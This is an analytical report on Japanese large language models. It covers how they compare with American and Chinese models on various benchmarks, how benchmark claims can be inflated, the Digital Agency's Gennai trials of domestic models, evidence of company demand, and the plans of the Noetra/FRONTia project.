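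Developers who adapt foreign models can offer customers a strong model now, at a price Japanese companies can afford. Rakuten's AI chief, Ting Cai, puts low cost first, according to Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025).

Developers can also change suppliers. Between December 2023 and February 2026, the Swallow team switched among models from Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI while improving its Japanese text and training methods. NVIDIA is another possible supplier. The NTT group is already using NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to improve tsuzumi 2, a model NTT trained from scratch, according to an NVIDIA executive in GamesBeat's *Japanese companies embrace Nvidia Nemotron open models*.

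Developers have to repeat the continued pre-training each time they change the base model, but they can reuse the Japanese text. A developer training a model from scratch can also use it, and AIST could bring both the text and the experience of preparing it to Noetra.

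## How close did Japanese models come to American and Chinese ones?

Japanese models trained from scratch have been about a year or more behind the best American models, and somewhat less behind open Chinese models of similar size. They do much better on questions about Japan, where some have beaten far larger foreign models. The apparent gap depends heavily on the test and who chose it.

### Exams, conversations and questions about Japan

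Many of the tests are multiple-choice exams. The score is the share of correct answers, so a model that guesses among four options gets about 25%. JMMLU, the test on which PLaMo 2 overtook the larger PLaMo-100B, has 7,536 questions in 56 subjects, most of them from an American collection called MMLU. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) describes how ten translators ran the questions through machine translation, dropped those that did not suit Japan and rewrote the rest in fluent Japanese. Cram-school teachers added a few subjects such as Japanese history. But *JamC-QA* (Oka, Shibata and Yoshida, 2025) points out that 52 of the 56 subjects are translations, so a high score mainly shows that a model can use general knowledge in Japanese.

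MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages, according to *FrameBench* (2026), and is based on a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) turns ten years of Japanese bar exams into 3,464 statements that a model must judge true or false. Guessing gets half of those right, so a score of 60% means much less than it would on a four-option exam.

JamC-QA tests knowledge of Japan. Its three authors all work for SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model developer. They had eleven people write new questions without using Wikipedia or similar sites, because questions drawn from those sites would favor models trained on them. The team then tested the questions on eight small models and removed any that at least four answered correctly, which left 1,045 of the 1,596 questions.

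One sample question is how to write 7 January 1989 in the Japanese calendar. The options for the year are Showa 62, Showa 63, Showa 64 and Heisei 1. The answer is Showa 64, because the emperor died that day and the Heisei era began the next day. A model that has only learned that 1989 was the first year of Heisei will get it wrong.

Japanese MT-Bench tests conversation by giving a model a task, such as drafting an email, extracting names from a text or playing a character, and then a follow-up request. A language model grades the answers, and the choice of grader can change the score a lot. LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B, the larger of LLM-jp's two April 2026 models, scored 7.82 out of 10 when LLM-jp used GPT-5.4 as the grader. It scored the equivalent of 9.27 when GPT-4.1 was the grader, according to the *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1* page from Third Intelligence, a company that trained the model further.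 Scores from different graders therefore can't be compared.

Graders also tend to rate answers in English highly and give too little weight to whether the Japanese is fluent, according to 鈴木 and 三上, two researchers at Preferred Networks.

Leaderboards combine results from many tests, run under the same conditions for every model. The best known in Japan are Nejumi, from the American software company Weights & Biases, and the Swallow project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2*. Both have replaced tests that became too easy. In May 2026, the Swallow project dropped a set of Japanese mathematics problems for this reason and switched to a stricter conversation grader.

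### Developers compared themselves with old rivals

In 2023, Japan's from-scratch models were clearly behind the first Swallow models, which were built on Meta's Llama 2. From 2024 on, developers began to announce victories over OpenAI's models:

| Date | Japanese model, all from scratch | Rival | Test | Rival's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | PLaMo-100B | GPT-4 | Jaster | About 18 months since launch |
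| December 2024 | LLM-jp-3 172B | GPT-3.5 | LLM-jp's own Japanese tests | About 2 years |
| May 2025 | LLM-jp-3.1 8x13B | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Probably Japanese MT-Bench | Almost 2 years |
| April 2026 | LLM-jp-4 8B and 32B-A3B | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Japanese MT-Bench | 20 months |

The first claim comes from Nakago's *Post-training completed for PLaMo-100B, a proprietary LLM with 100 billion parameters* (2024), and the third from NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4*.

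These claims may be true, but they are easy to overrate. Jaster is a collection of older Japanese language tests with short, fixed answers. A developer can train a model on examples in the same format, which gives it an advantage over a foreign model that has never seen them. Liu and colleagues list Jaster as a source of prompts they used to fine-tune LLM-jp-4. In June 2025, the Swallow project added a note to its leaderboard about "in-domain evaluation" of the LLM-jp-3.1 models, meaning that a test resembled their training data.

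The choice of test can also make a model look better. NII announced in April 2026 that LLM-jp-4 had surpassed GPT-4o on MT-Bench in Japanese and English. But GPT-4o scored higher on two other tests with the same grader, whose results LLM-jp published on the page for a later model. LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B scored 3.61 to GPT-4o's 4.07 on 400 questions written by people, and 3.70 to GPT-4o's 4.00 on a Japanese safety test.

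The ages in the table show no clear trend, so Japanese developers stayed about as far behind OpenAI throughout. They were less far behind Chinese models of similar size. LLM-jp-3.1 13B beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B eight months after the Qwen model was released, and LLM-jp-4 8B beat Qwen3-8B on Japanese MT-Bench eleven months after Qwen3-8B was released.

Preferred Networks chose stronger models for comparison in March 2026. Imamura's *PLaMo 3.0 Prime β版をリリースしました* compares a trial version of PLaMo 3.0 Prime with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two open models that were then seven to eight months old. PLaMo scored about the same as they did on many of the eleven tests. It was better at following instructions but much worse at competition mathematics, expert-level science and choosing between software tools over several turns.

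The comparison was not quite even. Imamura allowed the foreign models up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning but PLaMo only 12,288, which may have lowered PLaMo's mathematics scores. On the other hand, gpt-oss-120b ran at medium reasoning effort.

### What outsiders measured in 2026

The *Japanese Language* ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has only American models in its top five. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 94 points, followed by another Gemini model and three entries for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the best models.

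The best American models have since improved. By June 2026, Sakana AI was comparing its products with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Third Intelligence ran the most informative outside test of a Japanese model trained from scratch. It used a slightly modified version of the Swallow project's software to compare LLM-jp-4 with three foreign open models of roughly similar size, including NVIDIA's Nemotron. All scores are percentages of the maximum.

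| Test | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese conversation (MT-Bench) | 92.7 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| Japanese factual questions that combine several facts (JEMHopQA) | 63.9 | 47.4 | 23.3 | 56.0 |
| University-level questions in Japanese (MMLU-ProX) | 67.6 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 75.5 |
| Expert-level science in English (GPQA Diamond) | 49.0 | 63.6 | 59.1 | 71.2 |
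| American competition mathematics (AIME) | 38.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 88.3 |

LLM-jp-4 has the best results for its size in the first two rows, but in the last row it solved fewer than half as many problems as its Chinese rival. It is good at conversation and general knowledge but much weaker at long chains of reasoning.

### How many months behind?

One way to measure the gap is by how much earlier foreign models reached the same score. LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B, released on 3 April 2026, scored 67.6% on MMLU-ProX in Japanese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 68.9%, came out almost eight months earlier, on 5 August 2025. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B also scored higher, and the version tested dates from July 2025, more than eight months before LLM-jp-4's release.

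These are minimum figures. Third Intelligence did not test older foreign models, some of which may have reached 67.6% earlier. Neither rival was its maker's best model, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss-20b. Third Intelligence also ran the foreign models through an online service whose hosts may use compressed versions, so the full models could score higher.

On Japanese MT-Bench, a conversation test, LLM-jp-4 beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By this measure, the Japanese model, released in April 2026, was less than 20 months behind OpenAI. LLM-jp later raised its score to 8.00 with a 33-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored up to 8.98, but it also graded its own answers, which may have helped it.

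Step-by-step reasoning took longer to arrive. Preferred Networks first added it to PLaMo in March 2026, at least 15 months after OpenAI's o1 had it. Imamura illustrates the change with an old puzzle in which the Buddha must ferry a snake, a toad and a spider across a river, one at a time. If he leaves the wrong pair alone, one eats the other. PLaMo 2.2 Prime first sent the Buddha across alone, leaving the toad or the spider to be eaten. PLaMo 3.0 Prime found a correct sequence after a long train of reasoning, which briefly raised the possibility that the puzzle had no solution. Most of the reasoning was in English.

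Daisuke Okanohara, who now leads model development at Noetra, gave a similar overall estimate in a talk at the finance ministry's research institute in April 2026. He put China a few months behind the United States, and Japan, South Korea, France and others about a year behind. He has a commercial interest in Japan looking competitive, but his estimate of a year fits the scores above fairly well for general ability. It seems too short for difficult mathematics and science.

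### A foreign base brings its own delay

Japanese models built on foreign ones start from a higher level. In February 2026, the Swallow project reported that Qwen3 Swallow 32B averaged 0.609 out of 1 on the project's Japanese tests, the highest of any open model with up to 32 billion parameters.

However, adaptation takes time, and the foreign developer may release a newer model before the adapted one is ready. The Swallow team released its Qwen3 models almost ten months after Alibaba released the originals, and four days after Alibaba released its first Qwen3.5 models. ELYZA published two models based on Qwen2.5 on 1 May 2025, two days after Qwen3 came out. Some adaptations are quicker. Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B followed Meta's original by about three months.

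Japanese companies that adapt foreign models are often three to ten months behind the companies that supply them. The best Japanese models trained from scratch are not much further behind open rivals, but they cost far more to make.

Sakana AI's Fugu is a separate case because it passes work to other companies' models. In June 2026, Sakana AI claimed that Fugu Ultra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on tests of programming, science and reasoning. The company compared Fugu Ultra with Anthropic's published scores, using the higher one where both Anthropic models had a score. Sakana AI also reported that its models beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in further experiments, including ones with a Rubik's cube and Japanese handwriting.

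If the claim is right, a Japanese company was only weeks behind the best American models. But the result measures how well Fugu coordinates models and shows little about how well anyone in Japan can train one.

### Is the cause computation, data or staff?

Computation explains much of the gap with the largest American models, as the usual formula shows:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
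|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| LLM-jp-4 33B (2026) | 33.2 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba, 2025) | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion, if the same as for Qwen3-8B | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (2026) | 3.8 billion | about 12 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 |

Meta used about 16 times as much computation in 2024 as LLM-jp used for its 33-billion-parameter model in 2026. LLM-jp's run was still among the largest documented in Japan, and used slightly more computation than its 172-billion-parameter model. Okanohara estimates that the computation used to build AI models grows 4.6-fold a year, so a developer that keeps using the same amount quickly falls behind.

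The last two rows are a better test, because LLM-jp largely copied the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 had about 2.6 times as much pre-training, which could plausibly explain the eight-point gap on university-level questions, but hardly the fifty-point gap in competition mathematics.

Post-training is a more likely reason for that. Developers teach models to solve hard problems mainly through reinforcement learning, which Liu and colleagues did not use for LLM-jp-4. When Third Intelligence added reinforcement learning and more worked examples, the model's mathematics score rose from 38% to 43% and its science score from 49% to 55%. Its knowledge of Japanese facts hardly changed. The gains are small, probably because Third Intelligence did much less of this training than leading companies do. According to Okanohara, reinforcement learning already takes about as much computation as pre-training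 and will take more.

The amount of Japanese text in a model's training data matters mostly for knowledge of Japan. On JamC-QA, which tests this knowledge, Sarashina2-70B scored 68.1%, while Llama 3.1 405B, with almost six times as many parameters, scored 55.5%. Oka and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger amount of Japanese text in Sarashina's training. Training a model from scratch in Japan does not guarantee a high score, since a beta version of LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model scored only 49.1%, below Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-72B.

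Comparing NICT's model with foreign ones could further test this explanation. NICT trained its 208-billion-parameter model with 12 terabytes of Japanese text, according to ABCI's project summary, but does not seem to have published such a comparison.

Better text can also make up for less computation. Okanohara cites research in which improving data quality had the same effect as using several tens of times more computation. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* supports this on a smaller scale, with a pruned model that matched PLaMo-100B. But foreign companies can clean their data too, so better data helps Japan catch up only where its developers have text that others lack or clean their text better.

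Staff numbers are harder to establish. Okanohara says that a leading model takes a team of between a hundred and several thousand people and costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen. The LLM-jp-4 report has 17 authors. An author list is a poor measure of team size, but the difference is large enough to matter, because each stage of training needs specialists and a small team has to work on the stages one after another.

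### Where Japanese models lead

Japanese developers have the best evidence for their models' knowledge of Japan. These are the main results from the first JamC-QA tests, published in March 2025:

| Model | How it was made | All questions | Customs | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-8x70B | Built on SB Intuitions' own model | 68.8% | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Llama with added Japanese training | 61.1% | 57.9% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
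| Nemotron-4 340B | American | 57.1% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | American | 55.5% | 46.9% | 64.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Chinese | 54.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 65.3% |

The results call for some caution because SB Intuitions both wrote the test and built the winning model, Sarashina. The comparison also left out closed models such as GPT-4o, which might have done better than the open ones. Sarashina's lead is widest on customs and disappears in law and medicine. Oka and colleagues attribute this to questions included by mistake that weren't specific to Japan, such as how many permanent teeth people have. Sarashina still missed nearly a third of the questions. When asked the color of the warning light that a stopped vehicle displays, it chose red, like the lights on a police car, instead of purple.

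LLM-jp-4's win on JEMHopQA suggests that this advantage lasted into 2026, at least against open models of similar size.

PLaMo 3.0 Prime's lead in following instructions is also credible, because it beat Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b on IFBench, a test created outside Preferred Networks. It won on JFBench too, but that was to be expected, since Preferred Networks devised the test and made training data based on it. The company also claims top places in Japanese medicine and law. Morishige, who tried the finished version in June, found these claims interesting but did not repeat the tests.

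In translation, the best documented results come from models built on foreign base models. Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B ranked first in both directions between Japanese and English among the models the Swallow project compared in 2025, but its developers said users would still notice a difference from GPT-4o. In 2026, further training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's English-to-Japanese translation score by 7.3 points.

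Small size is another strength. Okanohara presented a PLaMo model with 8 billion parameters that finds objects in pictures from a description, such as the cardboard box with a red tag on the left of the upper shelf. It scored 85.2, against 81.6 for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. A warehouse robot needs this ability but can't carry the hardware that a very large model requires, so this result may be more useful to Noetra than any exam score. There is little evidence on speed beyond companies' own claims.

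### Long tasks and programming

Most of these tests end after one or two answers. Companies increasingly want models to work for hours as agents, which means planning, using software tools, noticing mistakes and continuing. A model can do well in conversation and still be poor at this, because one early error may spoil everything that follows.

According to Okanohara's slides, Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every four months. No such measurement seems to exist for a Japanese model trained from scratch.

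The few related results are discouraging. PLaMo 3.0 Prime was far behind both foreign rivals when it had to choose among several tools over several turns. Its successor, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, finished last in programming and web search in the company's own October comparison. The March version, 3.0 Prime, could handle about 64,000 tokens at once, twice as many as its predecessor but far fewer than GPT-5.2's 400,000 or Gemini 3.1 Pro's million. An agent that reads a large program or a long series of documents soon reaches that limit.

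Common programming tests reveal little about such work because they mostly require one short function at a time. They can also be misleading. The Swallow project gave ELYZA's reasoning model a low programming score that did not match the company's own result. The team found that the model sometimes wrote extra text directly after its code, which the scoring software could not handle, so the model may have programmed better than its score suggested.

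Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4* tests models on tasks closer to real work, including tool use and fixing real bugs in existing software (SWE-bench).

A Japanese government trial may be a better measure of everyday usefulness. Staff at the Digital Agency and several ministries are to compare answers from Japanese and American models in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The Japanese models include NTT's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. No results seem to be public yet. The results may understate what Preferred Networks can do now, because the company has since released several newer versions of PLaMo Prime.

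## Who uses Japanese models?

The central government is the best-documented user of Japanese models, although its own chatbot has run on American ones. There is much less evidence about companies' use of Japanese models, and most of it comes from the firms that sell them.

### Gennai started with American models

The Digital Agency opened Gennai, its AI service for civil servants, to its own staff in May 2025. In the first three months, about 950 of its roughly 1,200 employees used it more than 65,000 times in total, according to the agency's own count. The agency began a trial across all ministries on 28 May 2026, and about 180,000 officials should have access by March 2027.

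Gennai now offers more than 40 applications. Officials can search old parliamentary answers, ask questions about the law, have a document checked against the rules for official Japanese, or use a chat page for general work. The Digital Agency's list of applications from February 2026 shows that users of the chat page could choose among three Claude models from Anthropic and Amazon's Nova Lite, all of them American. The agency has also worked with OpenAI on government AI since October 2025, according to its project overview, *Government AI GENAI*.

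The one Japanese model on the list was PLaMo Translate, from Preferred Networks, which translates between Japanese and English.

### Fifty questions and an imaginary treaty

In December 2025 the Digital Agency invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer language models for the trial. Each model had to be secure enough for officials to enter information at the middle of three confidentiality levels. Applicants had to supply test results comparing their models with leading foreign ones, preferably from an independent tester. They also had to explain how they kept pirated material out of their training data.

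The Digital Agency then tested the models itself in online sessions. It prepared 50 questions, revealed them only during the session, and gave different companies different questions at random. One of the sample questions it has published asks for the main contents of the 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist, and a good answer should point this out. Another asks what is wrong with the argument that ice cream sales should be restricted because drownings rise when sales do. Others cover administrative appeals, Japanese grammar, the Meiji Restoration and how to obtain cannabis safely.

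Keeping the questions secret stopped developers from training models on them. But companies answered different questions, so the agency could not compare their results directly. The test was better suited to screening out poor models than to ranking good ones.

The agency chose seven models on 6 March 2026. By September it had signed contracts for five of them, according to its slides for a study group on AI in local government.

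| Company | Model | Contract by September 2026 | In the test on Sakura's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT Data | tsuzumi 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fujitsu | Takane 32B | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | Yes | Yes |
| NEC | cotomi v3 | Yes | No |
| SoftBank | Sarashina3 mini | Yes | No |
| KDDI and ELYZA | Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B | Not listed | No |
| Customer Cloud | Its own model | Not listed | No |

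CodeNote lists the KDDI model among those chosen in March, and Customer Cloud, a small Tokyo company, announced that it had also been selected. The agency does not seem to have explained why neither appears on the later list. The KDDI model is built on Meta's Llama, but the rules allowed foreign base models.

The agency required the five companies to supply their models for free in fiscal 2026, so the 180,000 officials are not paying customers. The agency was considering paying for the cloud computing. The companies get feedback from officials and a chance at a paid contract later.

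### A blind test against Claude and Nova

The agency arranged a test of three of the models on Sakura Internet's cloud service. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* calls this the government's first use of Sakura within the Government Cloud. This means a Japanese company runs the cloud as well as the model, although the processors are probably still foreign.

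In this blind comparison with American models, officials use the chat page as usual and pick the answer they prefer. The agency planned several rounds between September and November 2026 and intends to publish a summary this winter. No results were public as of early December.

The blind test should reveal whether officials notice a difference in ordinary work. It is less useful for judging accuracy, since a person who asks about an unfamiliar law may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. It also covers only chat, so a Japanese model could do well in it and still be unsuitable for the agent tools that Gennai gained on 20 October. The agency describes these tools as equivalents of Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

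### What officials think of Gennai

The first large survey of Gennai's users ran from 21 August to 18 September, and 6,439 officials replied. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) reports that 3,078 of them used Gennai at least once a week. Of these, 71.7% were satisfied and 54.4% thought it saved them an hour or more a week.

The agency estimated the average saving at 1.83 hours a week. It asked people to choose a range, such as one to three hours, and used the middle of each range. It counted "ten hours or more" as ten, and "hardly changed" and "don't know" as zero:

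0.351 × 2 + 0.109 × 4 + 0.052 × 7.5 + 0.032 × 10 − 0.006 × 2 − 0.001 × 3 ≈ 1.83

The last two terms are for people who said their work now took longer. If the officials who rarely or never use Gennai save nothing, the average over everyone who replied falls to a little under an hour. Even this average relies on people's own guesses about their time, and the replies came from fewer than 4% of the officials the trial is meant to reach.

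More than half of respondents hardly used Gennai, had never used it or had not registered. The most common reason, given by 1,166 people, was that they did not know how to use it. Another 994 said they regularly used a different AI service. Among regular Gennai users, 949 had received inaccurate or unreliable answers.

These results cover Gennai as a whole and cannot be credited to Japanese models, because the blind test was only starting when the survey ran and most chat users would have been using Claude or Nova. They do suggest that many of the officials who don't use Gennai need training first, and that a better model, Japanese or foreign, would not bring in most of them.

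### Translation and public comments

PLaMo Translate is the clearest case of a Japanese model in regular government use. Digital Agency staff have had it since December 2025, and Preferred Networks promotes it for administrative documents in *PFN's PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan's Government AI Project "Gennai"* (2025). The model translates texts inside the Government Cloud without sending them anywhere else.

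The agency had two reasons for choosing PLaMo Translate. In *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*, the agency stressed the need for models suited to Japanese expressions and writing styles. Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, also pointed out that Preferred Networks had designed and trained the model entirely in Japan, without building on a foreign model. Neither reason rules out a foreign model. The agency lists translation among the uses of Gennai's chat page, so officials could already translate with Claude. But translation is a narrow task that a fairly small, specialised model can do well, so it is a good place for a domestic model to start.

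In the second case, a 2025 experiment, Fujitsu and a central government agency that it did not name used Takane to sort public comments on draft rules into support and opposition and to summarise them. Japanese ministries invite such comments, and some drafts attract thousands or even tens of thousands. Officials confirmed that the system worked, according to Electronics Media, a trade publication that reported Fujitsu's announcement. Fujitsu planned to turn the experiment into a commercial service by fiscal 2026.

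Secrecy is a weaker argument here, because ministries normally publish the comments or a summary of them. Fujitsu had an obvious interest in using its own model, and the announcement does not seem to compare it with a foreign one. Gennai has its own application for sorting public comments, so Takane has competition inside the government.

### Five municipalities and eight hundred

Local government allows a more direct comparison because one company, Polimill, supplies both kinds of model. Polimill is Japanese and runs QommonsAI, an AI service for public offices. In 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications chose four of 16 applications for trials of trustworthy AI in public services. In one of these trials, Polimill is testing Preferred Networks' PLaMo in five municipalities, including Himeji.

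Polimill's main service uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AI News' *Polimill's Generative AI "QommonsAI" for Public Sector Adopts Azure OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports that Polimill will offer the model to about 800 municipalities and 300,000 officials. The model runs in Microsoft's data centres in Japan.

The five municipalities are part of a planned experiment, whereas the 800 have access to the service, though some of their officials may never use it. Still, a supplier that could choose either model for its ordinary business chose the American one, while the state is paying to try the Japanese one.

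Municipalities may find it easier to try domestic models in 2027. The Digital Agency has published part of Gennai's software for anyone to use, and plans to add templates around February 2027 for running language models on Sakura's cloud.

### What do companies buy?

Sales are much harder to trace than government trials. NTT's figure of 100 billion yen a year was only a target, and counts of enquiries, downloads or trial accounts do not measure sales. A company that asks about a model may buy nothing, and one engineer may download the same weights many times.

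Revenue from generative AI may not reflect demand for Japanese models. NEC and SoftBank sell OpenAI's models as well as their own, so an increase in either company's "generative AI" sales could come entirely from American models. Their sales also include consulting, servers and installation, which customers would have to buy even if they used a foreign model. To show demand for a Japanese model, a seller would have to publish how many customers pay for it and how much they use it.

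CodeNote reports that Mizuho, one of Japan's three largest banks, is working with SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions to develop a Sarashina-based language model for finance. The project makes sense because banks hold confidential records and use specialised terms. But joint development is an early stage, and a bank can run several such projects without putting any into daily use.

The Ibaraki schools have a more practical reason for using tsuzumi 2, because it runs where the files teachers need are stored. But this is also a trial, and NTT West, which supplies the model, is helping to evaluate the trial.

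### Most people in Japan who use AI use chatbots

The Consumer Commission, a Japanese government advisory body, surveyed AI users in February 2026. According to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026), a summary of its early results, 55% of people aged ten or over used generative AI. Of these users, 72% used chatbots and about 70% used AI at least weekly. More than half said it had improved their lives, and 1.5% said it had made them worse.

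The survey probably overstates use in the whole population, because the commission carried it out online. It first questioned 30,001 people, then chose 1,442 users for the detailed questions, with 103 men and 103 women in each of seven age groups, according to the Consumer Commission's *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026). People over 70 therefore counted as much as people in their twenties, although far fewer of them use AI, which makes the averages less representative of the typical user.

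The 72% combines all chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Japanese ones, so it doesn't give market shares. A survey of individual services by two NTT companies, *生活者がAIサービスに求める価値観に関する調査* (2026), found that most services were known to fewer than half of consumers and used by fewer than half. A new Japanese chatbot would have to overcome low awareness and use as well as any difference in quality.

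Surveys are even less useful for measuring the use of Chinese open-weight models, because people often use them under Japanese names. Someone who uses an ELYZA model based on Alibaba's Qwen would probably tell a pollster that they use a Japanese product. The number of Japanese models built on Chinese ones shows that developers rely on Chinese models, but not how many people use the models they build.

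### Does private data require a Japanese model?

Japanese suppliers have focused on customers whose data must stay on their own premises and on tasks that a small model can handle. The use of Tsuzumi 2 in the Ibaraki schools is an example of both, and PLaMo Translate is an example of a task that a small model can handle.

The Digital Agency requires the models in Gennai to process officials' data inside Japan, and its contracts forbid suppliers to train on the data. American models meet these conditions. A customer who only wants data to stay in the country can often use Claude or GPT through a Japanese data centre, so the first argument applies to fewer customers than it seems to.

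Keeping processing within Japan may become harder with newer models. *Can You Actually Run an LLM Inside Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) compared documentation from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that newer models were less likely to process requests entirely within Japan. A model that is "available" in Tokyo may still process some requests abroad. Hamamoto writes for a company that sells AI services, so the warning also serves its business, but customers can check the documents themselves. Hamamoto adds that the government generally requires cloud services to pass a security assessment called ISMAP, not to run in a Japanese data centre.

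A customer that wants to run a model on its own server cannot use Claude or GPT-5.4, but it can use foreign open-weight models. A Japanese seller has to beat those models on service, knowledge of Japan or trust.

Government demand also depends on policy. The Digital Agency says it will choose models on performance, whether they are Japanese or foreign, but it wants its purchases to create steady demand for domestic ones. These aims conflict if the foreign models do better in the blind test. The agency could still justify buying a slightly weaker Japanese model as a reserve. For fiscal 2027, the government plans a system that chooses among Japanese and foreign models for each task and can switch if a supplier fails or withdraws.

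The agency planned to open a call in November 2026 for Japanese models that it would pay for from fiscal 2027. Ministries are also due to start paying for Gennai from their own budgets that year. The share of their work that they then do with the Japanese models will be better evidence of demand than the free trial can provide.

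## What will Noetra build, and with which computers?

The Japanese models that civil servants are trying out mostly read and write text. Noetra wants to start with the same kind of model and develop it over five years into one that understands physical objects well enough to guide robots. The project's official name is FRONTia. In their July statement, Noetra and its founders described three stages, which roughly match the targets in NEDO's basic plan.

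| Stage | Noetra's date | What the model should do | NEDO's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | In phases from fiscal 2026 | Understand advanced Japanese, reason and follow instructions | No dated target |
| Omni-modal model | By fiscal 2028 | Process text, images, video and sound together | March 2029: recognise and reason about all of these, and produce synthetic data for training other models |
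| "Real-world Native AI" | Fiscal 2030 | Understand space and physical properties | March 2031: reason about physical properties too, as a base for companies' own physical AI models |

The dates agree, since fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029 and fiscal 2030 in March 2031. But Noetra is less definite about the last stage. It "plans to develop" the omni-modal model but will only "pursue the realization" of Real-world Native AI. NEDO similarly describes the project, in its summary of the winning bid, as meant to contribute to such an AI.

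NEDO set no target scores for any stage and will revise its measures every year. Noetra probably proposed some targets, because NEDO told reviewers in its call for bids to check whether applicants had numerical targets and could justify them. These targets do not seem to be public. According to METI's evaluation plan, the committee that selected the bid was to choose the tests for fiscal 2026, and energy efficiency will count as part of performance.

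METI set two targets that outsiders can check. The project must release the weights of at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030, and its joint research must produce 30 papers at leading conferences in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028. The first 30 will be difficult because NEDO planned to sign the contract in late August, and NeurIPS, one of the conferences METI names, normally chooses its papers in September. Two others, CVPR and ICRA, usually decide in winter, so papers submitted this autumn could still count.

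No model or paper from the project seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Noetra has until the end of March 2027 to release the first model. The Next Web reported in August that the model was more than a year away and would come in fiscal 2027. The Next Web may have misread the joint statement, which mentions "the fiscal year ending March 31, 2027", meaning fiscal 2026. If the later date is right, Noetra will miss METI's target in its first year.

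### Where the trillion parameters come from

News reports often say Noetra's model will have a trillion parameters. The figure seems to come from the Nikkei Asia report published on 12 April, more than two months before NEDO announced its choice. *Japanese Giants Unite to Build the Brain Behind the World's Machines* (Oramas, 2026) repeated it three days later.

Noetra and its founders gave no parameter count in July, and neither NEDO's basic plan nor METI's evaluation plan includes one. NVIDIA (2026) announced that Noetra's computers will support training "trillion-parameter-scale AI models" as the site expands, but this describes the computers' capacity and does not commit Noetra to a model of that size.

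Japanese companies were working towards trillion-parameter models before Noetra. SoftBank was aiming for a trillion parameters in 2024, and Preferred Elements, a subsidiary of Preferred Networks, tested pre-training a trillion-parameter language model in fiscal 2023 and 2024, according to NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*. Neither company seems to have released one. A trillion parameters is also less impressive now that China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

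A one-trillion-parameter model could not run inside a robot. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. It would be more useful as a teacher model, whose outputs are used to train smaller ones. For a factory, the quality of those smaller models will matter more than the size of the largest one. NEDO wants companies to develop "high-efficiency models" from Noetra's work, and Preferred Networks' engineers have experience training smaller models this way from PLaMo 2.1.

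### How does a model move a robot?

A multimodal model has to convert everything it receives into a common form. For images, an encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, which the model handles much like a token of text. Video takes many tokens. If the encoder makes 256 tokens from each picture and takes two pictures a second, an hour of video would be about 1.8 million tokens. A model that can handle 64,000 tokens at once, as LLM-jp-4 can, would have room for about two minutes of video.

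A model like this can describe a box on a shelf but can't make a robot pick it up. Developers therefore add a part that produces movements, which turns the model into a vision-language-action model, or VLA. NVIDIA's GR00T is a useful example because its design and test results are public, and NVIDIA intends Japanese developers to use it alongside Noetra's weights. NVIDIA described the first version, which has 2.2 billion parameters, in *GR00T N1* (2025) and has since released newer ones.

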